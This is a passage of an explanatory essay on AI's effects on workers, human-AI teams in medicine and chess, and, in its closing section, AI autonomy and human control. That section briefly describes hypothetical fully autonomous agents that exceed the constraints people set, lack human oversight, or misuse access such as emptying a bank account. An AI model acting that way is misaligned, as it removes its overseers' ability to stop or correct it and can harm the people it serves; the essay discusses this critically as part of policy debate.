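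That is debatable. A customer who pays in a cheque with a banking app is using software for something a teller used to do, so the phone helped automate some of tellers' work. The iPhone is still a good example of how hard it is to forecast a technology's effects, because someone who examined the first one closely would have learned very little about the future of bank tellers.

### One worker's automation can be another's augmentation

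The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves explain that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Air traffic controllers, they note, earn about three and a half times as much as school crossing guards, mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within days. But if a tool gives more people an expert's abilities, those abilities become less scarce, and their price may fall.

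Gans compares this with mass education. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly. Schools ended that advantage by teaching everyone else. Under the scheme of five types, education is expertise-levelling, and therefore only ambiguously pro-worker. Gans doesn't remember anyone saying that universal education was bad for workers, and he doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues believe it.

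The disagreement is partly about which workers to favor. Protecting the value of existing expertise favors the people who have it, while spreading expertise favors the usually larger group who don't.

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) models this in reply to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap. In the model, a job consists of two tasks, such as diagnosing patients and caring for them. Caring is a common skill, but only specialists are good at diagnosis, and without AI it is better for the same person to do both. Once an AI takes over diagnosis, anyone good at caring for patients can do the rest of the job.

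Suppose, using numbers that fit the model, that 100 specialists each earn 1 unit, the most they can produce, and 200 other people each earn 0.4 elsewhere. Once the AI does the diagnosing, each of the 300 could in principle produce 2 units, because they spend all their time on care. Splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes 40% of this, leaving 1.2. If the AI costs a quarter of that, up to 0.9 is left for each worker. At 0.9, the specialists lose a tenth of their pay. The other 200 workers, two thirds of the total, earn more than twice what they did before, so the AI has augmented them even though it was built to replace people at diagnosis.

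The favorable result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the product's price stays fixed even though output rises from 100 to 360, which rules out the problem Tadepalli describes. The second is that the AI is cheap. If its owner charged two thirds of the output instead of a quarter, all 300 workers would earn 0.4, so the specialists would lose more than half their pay and nobody else would gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have enough market power to charge that much.

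Taxi driving shows how the two sides can agree on a technology's effects but disagree on how to classify it. London's taxi drivers typically study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can find the way. Agrawal and colleagues count about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018, and more than ten times as many people driving for Uber alone by 2023. They see this as an opportunity for millions of people. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that American taxi drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. They agree that ride-hailing gave many people work and benefited customers, but they don't call it pro-worker.

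Augmentation can also hurt workers whom nobody set out to replace. The personal computer came out of the tradition that Engelbart helped found, and the internet mostly did things that no person could do. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that both mainly benefited people who were already well educated and well paid. Computers also displaced middle-income bookkeepers and clerks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that engineers who want to reduce inequality should look for skills that command unusually high pay and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

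This advice would change which software a hospital should want. Acemoglu and colleagues' definition favours software that makes the radiologist's expertise more valuable. Agrawal and colleagues would see at least as much promise in software that lets a nurse make the diagnosis, even though radiologists might well earn less as a result.

### Intentions and incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues concede a lot to their critics in discussing one of their real examples, Empowerment Companion. This AI assistant for low-wage workers, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it with Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology".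 They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance too.

They are just as unsure about More Like This, a tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. Their "tentative" answer is that the tool is pro-worker. If examiners use it to make deeper comparisons than they could before, their expertise becomes more valuable. If it only makes them faster, it may simply save labour.

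Tadepalli slightly misreports this as a question of whether the patent office uses the time saved to hire fewer examiners, but his practical point is good. An agency that gives grants for pro-worker AI would have to decide in advance whether such a tool qualified, and the answer depends on what an employer later does with it. Acemoglu and colleagues more or less agree, since they describe pro-worker AI as a vision of how to use technology and not as a distinct technology.

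Acemoglu and colleagues' most convincing example is a simple tool for food couriers in China who have impaired hearing. Couriers often have to telephone customers to get into a building, which is hard for this group. They completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a tool that turns their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. According to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, the gap in reviews closed, and these couriers then did better than the others, as their longer hours and experience would suggest. Of the five types, this looks more like expertise-levelling than creating a new task. The tool worked because one minor task had been stopping people from using skills they already had, and a designer can look for obstacles like that without forecasting wages.

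Gans also sees no reason to think companies are building the wrong AI unless they are ignoring some cost or benefit, as polluters ignored the cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that a company may automate to weaken its workers' bargaining position. Suppose a business makes 100, of which its skilled staff get 40. A machine that makes these staff easier to replace might reduce the total to 90 and their pay to 20. The owners would then get 70 instead of 60, even though the business made less.

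This is a reason to discourage some automation, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which tools are pro-worker by nature. Several of Acemoglu and colleagues' nine policy proposals would change incentives to discourage it. Tadepalli finds those proposals coherent but would rather call them redistribution.

### Defining the aim by how the tool works

Unger and Narayanan avoid the problem differently, by defining what they want in terms of the tool's features. Their white-box agents show their steps so a person can redirect them partway through. A buyer can check for this feature before using the agent, without knowing the elasticity of demand.

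The main obstacle is a shortage of process traces, which are records of how people get from a blank page to a finished product. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with no sketches or revisions, might produce a new painting in a similar style, but it couldn't talk anyone through the steps of painting one. Software is the main exception, because programmers have published enormous numbers of projects with the history of every change. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable.

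Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, where AI companies might have trained coding agents to produce finished programs directly in machine code, which computers run but people can hardly read. Programmers could then only accept or reject the result. They think this would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities. They suggest that AI is still at that stage in many other professions.

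An agent's speed also affects whether people work with it or delegate to it. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, working with them would be delegation at best, not conversation. An agent that takes that long encourages its user to hand over whole tasks, whatever its designers intended. Unger and Narayanan therefore treat fast response as a research problem in its own right.

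Neither problem is close to a general solution. A model may work so differently from a person that seeing its steps doesn't help, and making it work more like one might make it worse at the task. The work on process traces could also backfire because, as Unger and Narayanan note, the recordings needed to build a good partner for a lawyer could be used to build her replacement. Companies such as Mercor are already collecting records of how professionals work, and Meta has been studying its own employees.

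Their approach defines augmentation more clearly than a wage forecast does, but it offers workers less assurance. A developer can make sure that a scan reader shows its reasoning and leaves the verdict to a radiologist, but not that a hospital keeps five radiologists if one can now check all the scans the five used to read.

### How people use AI now

The distinction between automation and augmentation would still be worth keeping if it helped predict what happens to workers. Anthropic has tracked it for longer than most companies, in a series of reports called the Economic Index. The company counts a conversation with its Claude models as automated if the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input. The conversation is augmentative if the user works through the task with Claude, has it check something, or is trying to learn.

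In November 2025, 52% of conversations on the Claude website and app were augmentative and 45% were automated, according to Anthropic's January report (2026). The augmentative share had risen slightly by February, according to its March report (Anthropic, 2026). Automation was more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, with Anthropic classing 77% of their use as automated in September 2025. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026, even though coding tasks were moving from ordinary chats into more automated business systems.

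In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) compares products by how much users leave to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product built for agents, than in Anthropic's other apps. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the other apps, but one instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the same class of model.

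This is encouraging for Unger and Narayanan because it suggests that how people work with AI depends heavily on product design, which a company can change without building a different model. But part of the gap may exist because people who have already decided to delegate choose Claude Code.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 users' conversations to their answers in a survey. People who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They were also more likely to think that AI had made their skills more valuable. Respondents are far from typical workers, since about 30% have computing jobs and only 12% are women. But the result fits Agrawal and colleagues' argument. A manager who tells Claude to translate a report has automated the translation and augmented herself, and her survey answers don't show the effect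 on the translator she would otherwise have hired.

Only 10% of the same users thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

### Jobs for young people

The best-known evidence that the distinction matters comes from Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they combined payroll records for millions of American workers with Anthropic's figures on how people used Claude for each occupation's tasks. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in occupations where use was mostly automated, but not in those where it was mostly augmentative. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to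 AI was 19% below that of their peers.

So the distinction does seem to predict something. But every occupation in the 2025 comparison was using the same Claude, so the differences must come from the work and how people chose to use the tool, not from the tool itself. Junior programmers and customer service staff do a lot of well-defined work that is easy to hand over, and employers might have cut those jobs even if the software had been designed to assist people. Other things were also happening in these occupations, including a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom.

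Findings from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. But these studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, and exposure can mean that AI automates a job's tasks, augments the worker, or both. They are therefore better evidence of whether AI is hurting young workers than of whether a different design would help.

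Companies' own accounts fit the French pattern of less hiring without a fall in headcount. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles around AI, so the effect on workers depended on managers as well as the software.

Anthropic has seen the same thing happen to its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose in coding, sales and contract work. But junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The company tripled in size over the past year, so it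 had plenty of jobs to fill. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one that also sells the product, but its experience still casts doubt on the hope that design alone will protect workers. According to Unger and Narayanan, programming is the field where people can most easily read and correct an agent's work. Experienced programmers at Anthropic have benefited from this because they can tell good code from bad. Hiring managers there now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge, but beginners have usually acquired judgement by doing the junior work that agents have taken over. An AI assistant might train novice mechanics faster than any previous method, but only if airlines still have a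 reason to hire them.

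## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

Supporters of augmentation often assume that a person working with AI does better than AI alone, because each can catch the other's mistakes. If they are right, a hospital can protect both a radiologist's job and her patients' health by keeping her, but if the software does better without her, the hospital has to choose between the two.

### Three comparisons

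Researchers can compare a person using AI (a "team") with the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two does better. The first comparison shows whether adding the AI improves results, and the second shows whether adding the person does. Only the third shows whether the team is the best of the three options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it "human augmentation" when a team beats the person alone and "human-AI synergy" when it beats both.

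In one experiment, people used the same kind of AI tool to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. The table shows how often each was right.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team against person | Team against AI | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |

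A company selling the hotel-review tool could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 points, even though its customers would catch more fakes by using the AI alone. Conversely, if poor software distracts an expert, the team can beat the AI but do worse than the expert would have done alone.

Comparing a human-AI team with a person working alone sometimes makes sense, for example where the law doesn't allow a machine to do the task by itself. But most people who praise these teams mean that they do better than either the person or the AI alone.

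### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people without AI. But teams did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23.

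The result depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was fake, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better by 0.19. The 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

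Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people did better, the team outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI did better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54.

Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since built a successor to their analysis, in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them and update the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that, as of 26 October 2026, the successor covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

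| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer analysis confirms the older one. Its estimate of the loss is larger, but the margins of error overlap, so teams haven't necessarily got worse. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20. The new results also suggest why decision and creative tasks differ. Generative AI clearly outperformed people in decision tasks but did about as well as they did in creative ones, so teams had a lower standard to beat in creative work.

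Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This new finding is encouraging for supporters of augmentation. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, too few to show whether dividing the work helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

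The successor analysis has some weaknesses. Only 54 of its experiments measured the AI alone, so the comparison with AI alone, which is the most important one, rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which is slow to appear, so many of the experiments used models well behind today's.

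Any comparison of a team with the better of its two members, the person or the AI, is also slightly biased against the team. Researchers learn which one was better only after the experiment, and when the two are nearly equal, luck partly decides which one scores higher. A manager has to choose between them in advance, so can't count on picking the one that will do better.

### Doctors and researchers against newer systems

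On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), an "orchestrator" has AI models act as a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its conclusions.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes how the simulation works. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary of a case and has to ask for everything else. Another AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Every test has an estimated cost.

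The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical cases from an emergency department. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

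The comparison on the hard cases is a little unfair to doctors. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news report, that the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or to several doctors together. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases. Сизов adds that much of the performance comes from the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt and no orchestrator.

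The study compares AI with people, which is none of the three comparisons above. It doesn't test how a doctor would do with MAI-DxO's help, and it doesn't test treatment or whether real patients end up healthier. A planned study at a Boston hospital will be much more realistic, because real patients will talk to the system as well as getting their usual care. But it will still compare the system's advice with the doctors'.

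Another study used records of real emergency patients. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suspected heart inflammation because the patient had a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. The model worked from written records and didn't have to examine anyone or notice how ill they looked.

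A smaller trial did test doctors working with AI. One group of physicians could use GPT-4 while working through written cases, and another had only their usual resources. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the doctors who used it.

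In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on questions about managing patients than doctors without it. The doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor didn't measurably improve the AI's results.

AI has also started to beat experts at deciding what to investigate, a skill that many people expected to stay human for longer. Licklider's 1960 partnership left this to the person. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research and compared it with 24 recruited experts. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, which the experts also used, ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem. This efficiency had doubled about every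 three months since December 2025. Again, nobody tested an expert working with the model.

People do better on TASTE, a different test of research judgement. Anthropic collected experienced safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of research proposals. Other researchers agreed with those preferences about 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed at most 60% of the time. But TASTE measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than theirs would score lower when it disagreed with them. TasteVal measures what the experiments achieved, which is closer to what a laboratory cares about.

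### Where people with AI do well

The best-known evidence for augmentation comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. During text chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. It was trained partly on the conversations of the company's best agents.

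Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often.

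This is strong evidence because it comes from thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs. But the study only compares people who had the AI assistant with people who didn't. The assistant dates from 2020 and 2021, when few companies would have let such software answer customers by itself. A company choosing today would also want to know how well an AI agent does unsupervised, which the study didn't measure.

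A randomised trial of breast screening provides equally strong evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported reading. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, so that most had one human reader and the riskiest had two. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard procedure, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Radiologists working with the software found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms among healthy women.

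The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by software alone, so it doesn't show that the remaining radiologist was needed. It does support dividing the work, with software used to set how much human attention each mammogram gets rather than to give a second opinion on all of them.

The clearest recent case of people and AI together beating AI alone comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). Nikolas Zöller and colleagues took more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had made of 2,133 written cases and added diagnoses from five language models. A program combined the lists, so the physicians and models never worked together directly. Groups that mixed physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When the models missed the right answer, a doctor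 had often included it.

None of the doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and none could overrule it, so they contributed information without having to judge when to trust the AI. The models were also weaker than those of late 2026, and stronger models leave fewer mistakes for doctors to correct.

### How a person can make a good AI worse

Suppose an AI gives an answer and a person then accepts or changes it. The person helps by correcting wrong answers and does harm by spoiling right ones. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the person corrects a share *p* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *q* of its right ones, then the team's accuracy is:

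*a* + (1 − *a*)*p* − *aq*

The team beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy, *a*, is less than *p* / (*p* + *q*), where *p* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person corrects and *q* is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The table shows the results for a person who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. This person improves on the AI only if it is right less than about 83% of the time.

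| AI alone, right answers per 1,000 | Corrected by the person | Spoiled by the person | Team, right answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 150 | 70 | 780 |
| 800 | 100 | 80 | 820 |
| 900 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| 950 | 25 | 95 | 880 |
| 990 | 5 | 99 | 896 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. She ends up making the results worse because a better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. When the AI is right 950 times in 1,000, she improves the results only if she spoils fewer than one right answer in 38. A better AI's remaining mistakes may also be harder for a person to notice, which would lower *p*.

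Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, also lowers *p*. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Training may not be enough to prevent this, since Sánchez cites a trial in which bad advice from a model still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

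People also ignore good advice, which raises *q*. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that doctors may stop trusting a tool after seeing it make mistakes or raise too many alarms. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an experiment with professional radiologists, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, the best system would send cases either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to both.

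People can learn when to trust a tool only by finding out when it was wrong, and most experiments haven't given participants that feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Teams did somewhat better when participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better team performance when participants got this feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. The poor average may therefore underestimate what a practised team could do. But a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for a year or two that they missed a cancer.

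### Losing the skill

A person who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task. She would then correct fewer of the AI's mistakes and be less able to take over if it stopped working.

The most often cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards.

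If AI caused that drop, it is serious, because doctors could remove growths from six fewer patients in every hundred. But the study couldn't separate AI's effect from other changes between the two periods. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics also did far more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

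A Norwegian trial set up in advance to look for this effect didn't find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
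|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group's skill from before they had the AI to after they stopped using it.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. Many of the doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues also counted only growths of at least 5 mm. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, many of the additional growths found with the software were 5 mm or smaller. A doctor who had come to depend on the software might miss more of these small growths without any change in the Norwegian figures.

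People can also learn from working with AI. When the assistant in the customer-support study broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They could read its suggestions and see how customers reacted, whereas a doctor watching for a coloured box on a screen may learn much less.

### Chess as a temporary advantage

A year after losing to IBM's computer, Garry Kasparov helped launch "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He drew his first match, against Veselin Topalov, 3–3. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

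Mixed teams did best in "freestyle" chess tournaments, where anyone could enter with any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

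The teams won because the people and the programs had different weaknesses. Chess programs rarely missed a short tactical sequence, but they sometimes misjudged positions whose consequences were many moves away. A good operator knew which lines to examine more deeply and what to do when two programs gave different answers. As late as 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* as a model for the future of work.

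Then the programs got better at the things people had been correcting, and *a* in the formula above rose past the break-even point. Today, when a grandmaster and a top program disagree about a move, the grandmaster is nearly always wrong, so a team does best if the person accepts the program's moves. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw, so even a person who adds something has almost no room to improve the result.

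Human-AI teams had an advantage in chess, but it lasted for perhaps fifteen years after a machine first beat the world champion. Someone who studied freestyle chess in 2005 would have been right to recommend such teams at the time, but not as a lasting rule.

Chess is simpler than most work. Both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor can discover something that isn't in the patient's file, such as the fact that she has stopped taking her tablets. This kind of advantage could last much longer than fifteen years. But in other fields people's advantage could end sooner, because AI is improving very fast. If the trend in TasteVal continued for a year, AI's efficiency at choosing experiments would rise sixteenfold.

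### Who pays for keeping a person in the task

When an AI does better alone, keeping a person in the task does harm, usually to someone other than the worker whose role it protects. In the example above, the AI alone was right 950 times in 1,000, and the team was right 880 times. If these were diagnoses, 70 more patients would get a wrong one, and they would probably never know that the hospital had a more accurate option. Even when the team is no less accurate, other patients wait longer while someone checks work that didn't need checking.

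Keeping a person in the task can still be worthwhile when the AI's advantage is uncertain. MAI-DxO beat doctors in a simulation, but removing doctors from hospitals on that evidence would be reckless. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Staff using the system hadn't noticed the problem, which suggests that a person in the task protects against a faulty system only if someone also checks the results.

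Preserving human skill is another good reason to keep people doing the work. Patients already accept slightly worse care from trainees so that there will be experienced doctors later. If AI systems could fail for days or be wrong about a new disease, society needs some people who can manage without them. But hospitals can keep doctors in practice without giving patients worse care. Radiologists, for example, could read old scans whose outcome is known, which would also give them the feedback that ordinary work lacks.

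A patient may also prefer a human decision and accept a higher risk of error to get one. That is her choice, provided someone tells her the risk. Making the choice for her is much harder to justify. Laws that require human review have other purposes, such as making someone accountable for the result, and these have to be weighed against the extra errors.

Saving the radiologist's job is a weaker reason to keep her reading mammograms, because the hospital can take her off that task and still employ her for the rest of her work. The hospital or the taxpayer would then pay to keep her, and patients would not bear the risk of her missing a cancer.

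## Does keeping people in the work keep AI under control?

A radiologist who makes a good AI slightly less accurate might still be worth keeping, because she could notice and stop the AI if it began doing something nobody wanted. Many people who want AI to remain a tool apply this argument to the whole economy. They think AI will stay under control only if people keep doing the work and making the decisions.

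But having a job is different from having control. A hospital that replaced all its radiologists with software that only reads scans would still control the software. Another hospital could keep every doctor on the payroll and lose control of an AI agent that runs its records, bank accounts and drug orders. Control depends on what the AI can do without a person's agreement, and on whether anyone can stop it.

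### Capability and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy, the extent to which a system acts on its own, as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. People often talk about "powerful AI" as if a more capable system must also be more autonomous. Treating the two separately gives four kinds of system, since each can be high or low.

| | Acts only when asked | Pursues a goal without approval for each step |
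|---|---|---|
| **Limited capability** | A calculator | A weak agent, such as a robot vacuum cleaner |
| **Superhuman capability** | A narrow predictor, such as AlphaFold | A general agent that outperforms people at nearly everything (not yet built) |

The fear of losing control is mainly about superhuman general agents. A robot vacuum cleaner acts on its own, but anyone can stop it by picking it up. A superhuman predictor does nothing until someone asks it a question, although a criminal could still misuse the answers.

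In practice, capability and autonomy tend to rise together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI gets more capable. Each improvement in capability also makes more autonomy worth having, because people gain little by leaving a system to work alone for a day if it goes wrong in the first ten minutes.

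### The case for restraint

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people increases as they hand over more control to AI. The paper, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, divides systems into five levels of autonomy. The table applies these levels to a radiology department.

| Level | What the AI decides | Example |
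|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a report for a doctor |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | Sends a scan to the urgent or the routine queue |
| Tool call | How to use a function that people have chosen | Picks the settings for a measuring program |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and when to stop | Collects old scans and measurements until a report is ready |
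| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | Writes its own software to do whatever the request needs |

Mitchell and colleagues examine how increasing an AI agent's autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. But errors also build up. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. An agent connected to a bank account can make purchases easily, but it could also empty the account. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

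Their most striking example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of decisions that nobody can undo, but a much weaker reason to have someone approve every step of a routine task like booking a meeting.

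Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a fully autonomous agent, which includes writing and running new code. Coding agents already do this, and programmers use them because it is helpful. They also define a fully autonomous agent as able to go beyond the constraints people have set. If that is the important part, the danger comes from weak limits on what an agent can access, not from writing code.

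Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, where a fully autonomous system can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A government that wanted to prohibit full autonomy would have to decide which of these definitions to use. *Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation.

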